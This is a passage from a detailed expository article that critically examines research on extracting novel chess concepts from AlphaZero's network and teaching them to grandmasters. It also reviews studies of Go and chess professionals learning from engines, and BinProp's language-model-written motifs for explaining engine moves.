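Several features can then describe a single plan, but the results were modest. Poupart highlighted features that seemed to respond to the safety of pieces and to threats by rooks, both familiar ideas. A linear probe trained on all the features barely distinguished preferred continuations from rejected ones. When it labelled a position as coming from a preferred continuation, it was right 58% of the time. This result is consistent with the AlphaZero results, because Schut and colleagues fit a different vector to each plan and do not expect one direction to mark every good plan. But it suggests that allowing more features is not enough to isolate what makes a plan better.

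Poupart also warns that the way researchers choose the rejected continuations may bias what they find. The same applies to AlphaZero, because each vector depends on the alternatives the researchers selected. If the rejected continuation loses a pawn, the vector may reflect the lost pawn, whereas a comparison with a safe but passive continuation might capture how active the pieces are.

Another limit is that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess, as *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out. That paper examines a different network, which plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. A concept vector that holds across thousands of standard games might also depend on the usual starting arrangement.

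### Can a weaker network learn it?

The first filter is teachability. Schut and colleagues require a concept to be transferable, so they tried to pass each candidate from the finished AlphaZero to a student network that lacked it. The students were earlier versions of AlphaZero, which already knew chess, because an untrained network could not learn the game from a few prototypes.

For each concept they chose the latest version whose policy agreed with the finished network's on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They then divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and adjusted the student's parameters to minimise

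Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

over the training prototypes x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's move probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they are identical. After training, the researchers counted how often student and teacher agreed on the best move in the test prototypes, which the student had not seen.

Almost any lesson from a much stronger player could help, so the researchers trained a control group of students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These positions were also labelled with AlphaZero's moves, and the researchers first checked that they too came with meaningful plans. Students trained on prototypes improved considerably more on the concept's test positions than the control students did. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the prototype-trained students agreed with the teacher as often as a version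 of AlphaZero that had trained by self-play for between 10,000 and 250,000 steps.

That is good evidence that the prototypes are useful training material, but weaker evidence that each set teaches one particular concept, because even when tested on random positions, students trained on prototypes did better than students trained on random positions. If the prototypes taught only a narrow idea, most of the benefit should have appeared where that idea applied. The selection may have favoured positions that are instructive in general, such as ones in which a single plan is clearly best.

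As a further control to help separate these explanations, researchers could train a student on one concept's prototypes and test it on another's. If the student improved just as much, the two vectors would not represent distinct lessons. The published comparison covers only one concept's prototypes and random positions.

The students were also weak. The learning curves in the article start from a version of AlphaZero trained for 16,000 steps, when Kramnik saw only a crude grasp of material. Such a student can learn a lot from any well-played position, so it may improve without acquiring the advanced idea that the prototypes supposedly share. Students learned to copy the finished network's policy, so their scores measure agreement with AlphaZero and do not directly measure better results in games.

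Schut and colleagues report that this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They link the figure to the rule for choosing the student, which requires less than 20% agreement, so it is unclear how many candidates failed because a student could not learn them and how many the rule excluded before any teaching began. The figure does show that satisfying the original inequalities is weak evidence that a direction will pass this stage.

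### Do AlphaZero's games contain anything extra?

Before applying the second filter, which tests for novelty, Schut and colleagues checked whether AlphaZero's games produce activations that human games do not. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero, then computed the rank of each set of activations at several layers.

The rank of a set of lists is the number of independent directions the set covers. The lists (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. Schut and colleagues treat rank as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts.

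| Where in the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 (end of the main chain) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 (value branch) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 (value branch) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (policy branch) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games cover 412 more directions than the human games at layer 19 (about 5%) and 227 more at layer 23 (about 3%). The researchers concentrated their search on these two layers, which are also close to where the network chooses a move. So at least 412 independent directions at layer 19 occur in the AlphaZero sample and lie outside everything the human sample covers. The human games may also contain directions of their own, but we can't tell how many from the two totals.

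A greater variety of positions could also raise the rank. Schut and colleagues reject this explanation because the rank of the raw input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games than for human ones. That does not rule it out, because the rank of the input depends on which squares the pieces occupy and hardly at all on how the pieces are combined, whereas the later layers respond to combinations. Two samples could have nearly equal input ranks even if one contained many more unusual combinations of pieces.

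The measured rank may also depend on sample size. When there are more positions than activations, the number of positions does not limit the rank, but a larger sample could still include rare positions that activate further directions. The published comparison gives one figure for each set, with no range from repeated samples. A difference of 5% would be more convincing if it exceeded the difference between two random samples of human games.

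### The novelty score

Schut and colleagues score a concept by measuring how accurately they can rebuild its vector from directions prominent in human games, and how accurately from those prominent in AlphaZero's games. They find these directions with singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the table each accounts for.

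The article's notation contains a slip. Each row of the table Z is a position and each column is an activation, so at layer 19 Z has 17,184 rows and 16,384 columns. The article decomposes Z as UΣVᵀ and takes its directions from the columns of U. Those columns have 17,184 entries, one for each position, so they cannot be combined into a concept vector, which has 16,384 entries. The columns of V have the right length, so the formula works if V replaces U, or if the rows and columns of Z are exchanged.

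With h₁, h₂ and so on for the directions from human games, and a₁, a₂ and so on for those from AlphaZero's games, the novelty score of a concept vector v is

min ‖v − Σβᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σγᵢaᵢ‖²,

where each sum runs over the first k directions and the coefficients β and γ take whatever values give the smallest error. The first term is the error that remains after rebuilding v from human games, and the second is the error after rebuilding it from AlphaZero's. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games fit the vector better.

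For example, suppose k is 2 in a layer with three activations. The main directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in human games, and (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in AlphaZero's games. The vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) is a combination of AlphaZero's two directions, so its error with those directions is zero. A combination of the human directions can match the 0.6 but not the 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.8², or 0.64. The novelty score is therefore 0.64 − 0, or 0.64. For the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), the human error is zero and the AlphaZero error is 0.64, so the score is −0.64.

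The result depends on k. If both sets in the example included a third perpendicular direction, each could rebuild any vector perfectly and every score would be zero. Using all the available directions in the real data would favour AlphaZero's games, which have more of them. Schut and colleagues therefore use the same k for both sets, repeat the calculation for a range of values of k, and accept a concept only if its score is positive for all of them. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter.

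### New to human games, or new to people?

Nearly three quarters of the concepts that reached this filter passed it, perhaps partly because the filter favours them. The researchers found the vectors by contrasting continuations from AlphaZero's games, so the vectors are likely to fit activations from such games even when the underlying idea is ordinary. Scoring familiar concepts the same way would show how strong this bias is. If vectors for concepts like the bishop pair, or vectors learned from continuations in human games, often received positive scores too, a positive score would be poor evidence of novelty.

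A deeper difficulty is that the score compares games but is used to support a claim about what people know. It measures whether the positions that grandmasters reach activate a particular direction in AlphaZero's network. Grandmasters may understand an idea but seldom play it because it is risky, takes too long to calculate at the board, or depends on an opponent who allows it. The idea could then receive a high score even though they know it. Conversely, players may often reach positions that activate a direction without recognising the idea that makes those positions good.

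The initial selection of positions does not solve this problem. The disagreement between the two versions shows that AlphaZero's preference changed late in training, but human players may have known the idea for a century, since a program that teaches itself need not learn things in the order people found them.

Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective. A concept their method finds may be closely related to known ones, such as sacrificing material for a lasting advantage. They argue that it can still be new if it applies to particular arrangements of pieces where a player would ordinarily follow a different principle. That is a reasonable meaning of "new", but a more modest one than having no human counterpart at all. The numerical score cannot distinguish between the two.

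As a more direct check, Schut and colleagues showed the prototypes to four grandmasters to see whether they would find AlphaZero's moves, and asked for their comments.

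## Did the grandmasters learn the concepts, and was opening the network necessary?

All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move more often after studying its solutions. Between them they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. But Schut and colleagues did not compare this training with any other kind. Professional players have also improved through ordinary use of engines, without anyone examining a network's activations.

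### The lesson and the tests

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth between 2600 and 2700. At least one of them, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's style, because he had studied its play closely as a co-author of the probing study.

Each of the four players worked at home on a different set of three or four concepts. In Phase 1 they had two hours to solve four puzzles per concept, giving a move and writing down their thoughts. Each puzzle was the starting position of one of the concept's prototypes. In Phase 2 they spent an hour going through the same puzzles with AlphaZero's answers. Phase 3 was another two-hour test, with new puzzles from the same concepts. Three players had about ten minutes per puzzle, and the fourth, who had more puzzles, had seven and a half.

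The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to Phase 1 or Phase 3, so any difference in difficulty between the two tests was due to chance. They never gave the players labels for the concepts, so the players had to work out what the puzzles had in common.

According to the preprint, the answers in Phase 2 came from a tree search of up to 10,000 simulations. Schut and colleagues showed the players AlphaZero's main continuation, along with its second and third choices near the start. This is much like the analysis any chess engine provides. The players never saw a concept vector, so the network's activations affected the lesson only by determining which positions they studied.

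An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments gave the wrong reasons for it. The scores therefore measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as playing well or, for an overseer, noticing when a machine is wrong. The researchers removed positions where AlphaZero's evaluation looked unreliable. They did not require AlphaZero's move to be much better than the alternatives, because that would have left mostly tactical puzzles.

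A player could miss some of the puzzle answers without misunderstanding anything. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero played a pawn move that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move" because other moves carried no risk and left the opponent chances to go wrong. In another drawn position, AlphaZero moved its rook to d1, while the grandmaster wanted to move the rook or the king to e1. Schut and colleagues concede that this puzzle taught little, since many other moves were just as good.

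### The scores

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 (as printed) | 1 |

The 7/15 is probably a misprint for 7/16, which fits both the article's gain of 6 percentage points and the preprint's score of 44%. The researchers do not say which player had which score. Nearly half of the total gain came from the player who had solved nothing in Phase 1.

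The four players covered 13 concepts in all. Their scores rose on 8, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles out of 4.

### A concept that one player seems to have learned

Schut and colleagues describe one concept more fully than the others. It involves plans that improve a player's own pieces and restrict the opponent's, often by exploiting a tactical weakness. One grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0/4 to 2/4.

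In one Phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3 for White, which develops the bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5. If Black attacks the bishop with the pawn move 9...h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

The pawn's position matters a few moves later. In one line Black castles, the two sides exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, uncovering an attack on the queen by the bishop behind it. White takes the knight with 13.hxg4, lets Black capture the queen, and then captures the bishop. On the usual scale, White has given up nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six. White stands better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is then vulnerable, but is losing if the pawn is on h7.

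Players have long known how to provoke a weakening pawn move. Schut and colleagues suggest that what may be new is using the provocation to prepare a queen sacrifice that pays off only in the long term. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster agreed that 9.Bg5 was "clever as it provokes h6", but gave more familiar reasons. A pawn on h6 makes advancing another pawn to f5 less attractive for Black and gives White a target for a pawn advance. The grandmaster's published comment does not mention the queen sacrifice, which occurs in a side line and not in AlphaZero's main continuation.

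A chess blogger uses the same example in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess, to question how much the players learned. The blogger suggests that strong players often notice a familiar idea in a position but reject it because they miss a critical move later on. Here a player would have to see several moves ahead that the sacrifice works with the pawn on h6 but not on h7. If AlphaZero finds 9.Bg5 because it calculates better, the puzzle does not show that the grandmaster lacked a concept.

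The two puzzles the player solved in Phase 3 involve quieter ideas. In one, 24.Bb3 forces a black rook onto a passive square before White starts to play on the other side of the board. In the other, 22...Bc6 prevents a pawn advance and improves Black's bishop. Both fit the researchers' description of the concept, but neither has much to do with a queen sacrifice, and the article says it may not be clear exactly what the concept's puzzles have in common. The player may have learned AlphaZero's concept, or the lesson may just have been a reminder to consider quiet, restraining moves, which every grandmaster already knows about.

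### A concept that was not learned

Another concept is about gaining and using space while behind in material. In the Phase 1 puzzle, White is a pawn down, and the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, 33.g4. In AlphaZero's continuation, White puts the queen behind the kingside pawns and advances them slowly rather than hurrying to win the pawn back, while Black's pieces have little to do. The grandmaster understood the general plan but missed the idea of moving the queen to g2.

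In the Phase 3 puzzle, AlphaZero plays 18.a4, starting a pawn advance that weakens Black's pawns. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black can reply 18...Rc5 to try to keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook is badly placed on c5, and White's pawn continues to a6.

Schut and colleagues conclude that the player did not learn this concept, perhaps because people give space and active pieces lower priority than AlphaZero does. The blogger's explanation fits equally well, since the grandmaster considered the right move but misjudged one reply. The researchers noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their Phase 3 comments and then chose another. Those answers counted as wrong, so the scores may understate how often the players recognised an idea.

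### How strong is the evidence?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error does not seem to fit the other published results. A standard error indicates how far an average is likely to be off by chance, so a gain seven times its standard error would be very strong evidence of a real improvement.

The total gain was 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, with 8 concepts up, 3 unchanged and 2 down. The least spread-out set of changes that fits these totals has five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. The squares of these changes add up to 25, so their variance is

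(25 − 11²/13) / 12 = 1.31,

and the standard error is √(1.31/13), or 0.32. Any other set of changes that fits would give a larger value. The published 0.12 might be the square of the standard error, since the square root of 0.12 is 0.35. Only the individual answers could settle this, and Schut and colleagues have not released them, to protect the players' privacy.

With a standard error of 0.32, the gain is about 2.7 standard errors above zero. Chance would produce a result that far from zero about 2% of the time if the 13 concepts were independent, but they were not fully independent because they came from only four people. A cruder test that counts only the direction of each change gives weaker evidence, since chance would split ten changes at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time. The players probably improved, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

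It is harder to say why the grandmasters improved. After an hour with AlphaZero's answers, a player might just look for stranger or quieter moves. One grandmaster, for example, sacrificed a bishop for an attack that leads only to a draw, where AlphaZero kept its advantage with a modest pawn move. On seeing the answer, the grandmaster called the sacrifice "too emotional". After that experience, a player may choose the quiet move next time, whatever concept the puzzle belongs to.

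Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unusual ideas. A control group taught with unrelated positions, like the one the researchers used for the student networks, could have tested this argument, but it would have shown little with only four players.

The study also did not test whether the improvement lasted. An experiment on a much simpler task gives some reason to doubt that it did. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, asked 177 people to plan routes through small networks in which each step won or lost points. The players formed chains of eight, and each watched the previous player's route before choosing one. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm. People tend to avoid routes that begin with a large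 loss, even when a larger gain follows, so the researchers gave the algorithm the opposite tendency.

Players directly after the algorithm in the chain scored higher, but the benefit soon disappeared further down. Players copied the algorithm's solutions less faithfully when those solutions conflicted with their own tendency to avoid losses. A grandmaster with an hour to study a solution has a much better chance of understanding it than someone who watches a 15-second animation. Still, several of AlphaZero's ideas also involve giving something up early for a later benefit, and players might return to their usual choices.

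### What Go players learned without looking inside

Go professionals had an excellent opportunity to learn from machines after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, examined about 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. They used Leela Zero, a superhuman open-source Go program, to measure the gap between each move and the program's own choice:

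gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move),

where V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move would leave the player with a 54% chance and the player's own move leaves 50%, the gap is 4 percentage points. The average over all moves was 3.52 points.

While players could see only AlphaGo's moves and had to guess the reasons for them, the gap hardly changed. After Leela Zero became available in October 2017, they could also see the program's candidate moves, its estimated chance of winning after each one, and the continuation it predicted. The gap then fell markedly for each player's first 50 moves, but not for later moves.

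South Korea's mandatory military service, which lasts 18 to 24 months for men, allowed a further check. Some professionals were serving when Leela Zero appeared and had no access to the programs. Players with access improved significantly, while those without it did not. Military service may also reduce practice and competition, so access to the programs might not explain the whole difference.

Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning process and not from its actions alone. By "reasoning process" they mean Leela Zero's evaluations and continuations. Nobody extracted concepts from its activations. Players could also use Leela Zero on any position as often as they liked, which they couldn't do with AlphaGo, so the improvement might have come from that freedom as much as from the additional information.

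Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) also found an overall improvement in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?*, which compared 749,190 professional moves with an AI program's solutions, before and after such a program became public. Players chose better moves, closer to the program's suggestions, and made fewer and smaller mistakes. The improvement was again greatest early in the game. In an October 2023 version, Choi and colleagues report larger gains among younger players and in countries with more exposure to AI. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), reviewing this work in *Computers and chess masters*, put the improvement at over half a percentage point within a year, levelling off at two points in less than two years.

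Some of this improvement may be memorisation. Positions near the start of a game recur, so a player can look up the program's answer and remember it. Shin and colleagues found no improvement later in the game, where positions vary much more and a general idea would be most useful. Concept extraction might help there, because it is meant to find ideas that carry over to new positions. The lack of improvement could also mean that the middle of a Go game depends on calculation that no teaching method can pass on.

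### Copying, novelty and variety

If players only copied the machines, they might all begin to play alike. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. They found that decisions may have improved after superhuman AI arrived, and that the improvement coincided with more moves that nobody had played before. But in *The dual edges of AI*, a study of matches from 2003 to 2021, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe AI as advancing knowledge while reducing diversity. These findings are compatible, because a new move reduces variety if everyone then adopts it.

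The changes at the very start of the game were small. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, focusing on each side's first move. The variety of these openings rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings in 2018 differed sharply from the year before, but the yearly rate of change soon fell back to its earlier level. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the early 1930s had invented many.

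Beheim suggests that human and AI play had already largely converged on the same openings. But two opening moves can show only a small part of what players learned, since Shin and colleagues found improvement over each player's first 50 moves. Still, Beheim's result shows that a superhuman program need not overturn what people know, since centuries of human play had already found good first moves and the programs mostly changed later ones.

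### Chess players had less to gain

Chess players were already learning from computers in the 1980s, when West German players had access to chess computers and Soviet players generally did not. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study by Gaessler and Piezunka which found that the West Germans improved more, although the computers helped only players who were weaker than the machines.

Bilalić and colleagues compared over 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 with the choices of Stockfish 16. Half of the moves came from each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 players over 65, and the other half came from their opponents. The top players' accuracy rose as engines became stronger, with a correlation of 0.75. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because two things that both increase over several decades will often correlate strongly. Juniors improved suddenly in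 about 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading.

The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no visible effect on the top chess players. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that these engines arrived too late to make much difference. Conventional engines were already far stronger than any human, and the new ones added fewer than 30 Elo points. The study also left out the first ten moves of every game, so it may have missed learning in the opening, where Go players improved most.

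Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced him and that he had "become a very different player in terms of style." He was in the middle of a 125-game unbeaten run and had begun to sacrifice material more often for long-term activity. By Stockfish's standard, though, his moves in 2018 and 2019 were slightly less accurate than at his peak in about 2012 and 2013. A player can therefore adopt a machine's ideas and succeed with them without becoming more accurate by this measure. The grandmaster study, by contrast, measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves but not whether the players won more games.

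Carlsen could study only AlphaZero's games and other people's analysis of them, not concept vectors. DeepMind released ten of the games in December 2017 and another 200 a year later, and Sadler and Regan published many more in *Game Changer* in 2019. Sadler and Regan read the games and identified recurring habits, such as advancing the pawns near the edges of the board with moves like a4 and h4. Schut and colleagues object that people who read games this way interpret them using ideas they already have, and may overlook anything that does not fit.

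That objection is fair, but it may also apply to the extracted concepts. Schut and colleagues write that AlphaZero's play in the puzzles is distinctive because it uses the whole board, gives material low priority, and prefers space and active pieces. Readers of the games had already noticed much of this. The extraction method may have found something more precise than these descriptions convey. Its clearest practical advantage is that it can automatically collect positions that may share an idea, whereas Sadler and Regan had to find their examples by hand.

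### The missing comparison

To find out whether this advantage helps people learn, researchers would need to compare studying the extracted concepts with ordinary engine analysis for the same amount of time. They could randomly divide strong players into two groups. One group would study prototypes of the concepts, as the grandmasters did, and the other would use an engine to analyze positions that nobody had grouped by concept. Both sets of positions should come from the pool on which two versions of AlphaZero disagree. Otherwise the first group might do better only because its positions were harder or more instructive.

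The second group should be able to try its own moves and see the engine's replies, since players normally use engines this way and it may be part of why Leela Zero helped Go professionals. Schut and colleagues suggest adding such interaction to future lessons. Both groups would then solve unseen prototypes and a set of ordinary positions, right after the lesson and again some weeks later. An independent engine could measure how much expected score each answer loses, so that a good move would earn credit even if AlphaZero would have played a different one.

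If the first group improved more on the prototypes, extraction would have added something to ordinary study. If it also did better on the ordinary positions, the benefit would extend beyond the selected puzzles. If both groups improved equally, grouping positions by concept would have had no detectable teaching value, even if the concept vectors correspond to something real in the network.

Such a trial would need many more than four players. Suppose the true difference between the groups were half a puzzle per concept, and scores varied at least as much as the grandmasters' did. Each group would then need to complete at least about 80 tests, each on one concept, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. With three or four concepts per person, that means at least 20 to 27 players in each group. Few of them could be among the world's best players, and Schut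 and colleagues suspect that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge can learn these concepts from prototypes alone. Weaker players might need an explanation as well.

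## Can the concepts be put into words that people can check?

The grandmasters learned from examples, and nobody told them in words what the examples had in common. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not provide a written description". They add that a truly new concept may need a new term, because any description in existing words will resemble existing ideas. Still, a description is more useful than examples to anyone who has to judge a machine's choices, because they can test it on new cases and find out if it is wrong, whereas with examples each reader has to guess the rule.

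It can be hard to guess what a concept is from its puzzles, as the concept that one grandmaster seems to have learned shows. In the puzzle described earlier, a bishop provokes a pawn move that later makes a queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays the quiet move 21.Qd2 and five moves later offers a pawn with 26.b4, although this weakens the protection of White's king. Schut and colleagues describe both as quiet moves that improve a piece and prepare an unusual long-term sacrifice, but they are not sure that this is what the two puzzles have in common.

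### Linking new concepts to named ones

As a partial remedy, Schut and colleagues drew a graph. Each point is a concept vector, either a new one from AlphaZero or one for a concept that people have already labelled, such as a term in Stockfish's evaluation. Arrows connect the points, and each arrow's weight depends on how closely the two concepts are related and how often they occur together. A new concept's labelled neighbours may hint at its meaning.

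The researchers discuss how the new concept in these two puzzles is linked to space and to recapture. The arrow from the concept to White's space is positive, and the arrow back is negative. The researchers take this to mean that the plan gains space, and that gaining space is easier for a player who has little of it. The arrows to and from recapture are both positive, perhaps because the plan ends by winning back material.

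These readings are plausible, but the researchers supplied them after seeing the arrows. If the arrow from space had been positive, they could have said that a player with plenty of space is well placed to gain more. Space is also such a broad idea that a link to it would hardly distinguish this concept from another in the study, which involves gaining space while behind in material. Schut and colleagues offer the graph only as a starting point, and a player can't use it to decide whether the concept applies to a new position.

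### A test that a description can fail

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) described positions with motifs, which are yes-or-no properties such as "the player to move is ahead in material". Each motif is a short Python function, so a program can check it on any position. They used motifs to explain why Stockfish 18, the strongest chess engine at the time, rated one move above another. They tested whether motifs separate good positions from bad ones, but they did not look inside a network or test whether the engine uses motifs in its reasoning.

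An explanation of this kind names something that becomes true after the better move but not after the worse one. The difference may take several moves to appear, so the researchers had Stockfish play on from both moves. For each of 100 starting positions from master games, they collected three groups of later positions:

- 12 positive positions, which follow the best move and in which the player still has a modest advantage;
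- 12 negative positions, which follow a weaker move and in which the player has no such advantage;
- 8 nearby-negative positions, which follow the best move and begin like a positive continuation, but in which a later mistake has thrown the advantage away.

A language model sees four of the positive positions and four of the negative ones, and has to find a motif that is true of the positives and false of the negatives. The researchers then test the motif on the other eight positives, the other eight negatives and all eight nearby negatives. The motif's generalization score is

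min(accuracy on positives, accuracy on negatives, accuracy on nearby negatives).

In one of Press and Golubev's examples, Stockfish preferred the pawn capture cxd4 to the queen capture Qxb5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" was true of the positive positions and false of the negative ones, but it was also true in a nearby-negative position, where the advantage had gone. Press and Golubev call such a motif brittle. The pawn on d6 shows which of the two captures came first, but reveals little about why one was better.

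Suppose this motif were right about all eight hidden positives and all eight negatives, but only one of the eight nearby negatives. It would be right about 17 of the 24 positions (71%), but it would score only 1/8 (12.5%). The nearby negatives therefore guard against a weakness of probes, which can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies a concept.

### Searching for motifs

Press and Golubev's method, BinProp (short for "binary properties"), builds up a list of motifs before it explains any particular move. It uses 200,000 positions from strong players' online games. In half of them, the player to move is clearly better by Stockfish's evaluation, and in the other half clearly worse. In each of 100 rounds, a language model writes a motif f, and a program computes

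Δ(f) = share of better positions where f is true − share of worse positions where f is true.

"Ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones, which gives it a Δ of 56 percentage points. The program rejects any motif with a Δ of one point or less. If a motif already on the list is true in more than 70% of the better positions where a new one is true, the program keeps whichever has the higher Δ. One candidate was true of 10,870 better positions, and the player was ahead in material in all of them. Its Δ was 9.7 points, so the program dropped it. The language model then gets the result, along with some positions where the motif was wrong, and tries again.

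To explain a move, BinProp checks each motif on its list against the four positive and four negative positions. A motif's fit is its accuracy on the positives or on the negatives, whichever is lower. BinProp ranks the motifs by Δ × fit and returns the top three.

### What BinProp achieved

Press and Golubev compared BinProp with simply asking the same language model for three motifs. They tested two models from Anthropic (Fable 5 and Opus 5), two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and four that anyone can download. The table gives the mean generalization scores as percentages.

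| Model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 15.9 | 31.4 |
| Opus 5 | 4.9 | 29.1 | 19.0 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 | 25.4 | 18.1 | 30.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 | 23.3 | 14.1 | 29.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9 | 21.6 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3 | 21.4 | 5.1 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2 | 17.4 | 10.9 | 26.4 |

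Every model did better with BinProp in both games, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's small gain in chess could be due to chance. When asked directly, the models mostly listed details of the boards they were shown. Fable 5, for example, proposed that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. This description fitted all eight boards it was shown, but also every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

BinProp had far more information than a model that saw only eight boards, and its feedback may not be the main reason for the gain. In shorter runs of about equal cost, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored higher when they wrote each motif without seeing earlier attempts or results. Checking the motifs against the boards at hand made a much clearer difference. When the ranking used only Δ, removing that check cut Qwen3.5's score from 17.8% to 1.6%. The gain probably comes from having many widely useful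 motifs and picking the ones that fit the boards.

Random guessing would score about 35% on average, which is higher than any score in the table. It would be right about half the time in each group, but the score is the lowest of the three groups' accuracies, and each group has only eight boards. A motif can do worse than guessing if it gives the same answer on all the similar boards that follow the best move, because it then gets either the positives or the nearby negatives wrong. Some of BinProp's gain could therefore come from motifs whose answers vary more from board to board, whether or not they vary for a good reason.

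Press and Golubev have separate evidence that the generalization score measures something useful. They built simple evaluation formulas from random sets of ten motifs and checked how often each formula agreed with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better. Formulas built from sets with higher scores agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

In Go, the motifs came from positions that KataGo, a strong open-source program, had evaluated. Many estimate territory or the danger to groups of stones. One compares how many stones each side has in groups close to capture. For AlphaGo's move 37, the researchers found three existing motifs that hold after it but not after KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives. These motifs describe something about the move, but with dozens of motifs and only four moves to compare, a few would probably fit by chance. BinProp also raised every model's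 score in shogi. In draughts it helped seven of the eight models, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

### Can people read the motifs?

To turn a Python function into sentences people can read, a script records which condition made the function true and which facts about the board it used, such as a bishop on d3 attacking g6 and h7. The script puts these facts into standard sentences, and a language model rewrites them. Another script checks whatever it can against the board. Press and Golubev calculate the scores from the functions rather than the finished text, so a high score does not guarantee that the text conveys the motif.

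Some motifs would be hard to convey in any sentence. Of Fable 5's 20 chess motifs, 19 combine several ideas. One of them can be true because of a profitable capture, pressure on a weak pawn, an advanced pawn or an attack on the king, if certain other conditions also hold. Two positions can satisfy this motif for unrelated reasons, so it is hardly "a unit of knowledge" in Schut and colleagues' sense. Opus 5 scored almost as well with simpler motifs, two thirds of which concern a single idea. One of its more unusual motifs concerns the share of each side's possible moves that would put the moved piece in danger of capture. It is true when the opponent's share is at least 12 percentage points higher than the player's. This property may have no standard name in chess, but anyone who knows the rules can understand it, and a program can check it.

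Fifteen titled players were shown pairs of positions, each with two unlabeled explanations of why one position was better than the other. The same language model wrote both explanations, one using BinProp and one using direct prompting. The players chose the better explanation, and they preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval of 48.5% to 70.9%. The interval includes 50%, so players in general may have no preference. On questions where everyone agreed, the figure was 74.6%, but the interval was even wider. The players judged how convincing the explanations were, and nobody tested whether the explanations helped them play better.

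Researchers could combine BinProp with concept extraction, although neither team tried it. For a given concept, they could use positions from AlphaZero's preferred continuations as the positives, and positions from the rejected continuations that branch off late, which Schut and colleagues already use, as the nearby negatives. A motif that scored well on new prototypes would be a tested written description of the concept. If no motif scored well, the concept might have no short description, or the language model might have failed to produce one.

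### Commentary, plans and facts

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, used a network's activations to write explanations of chess moves, but only with concepts that already have names. They trained linear probes on Leela Chess Zero's activations to detect Stockfish 8's evaluation terms, then measured how much a move changed each concept's score. They gave the concepts whose scores changed most to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to comment on the move.

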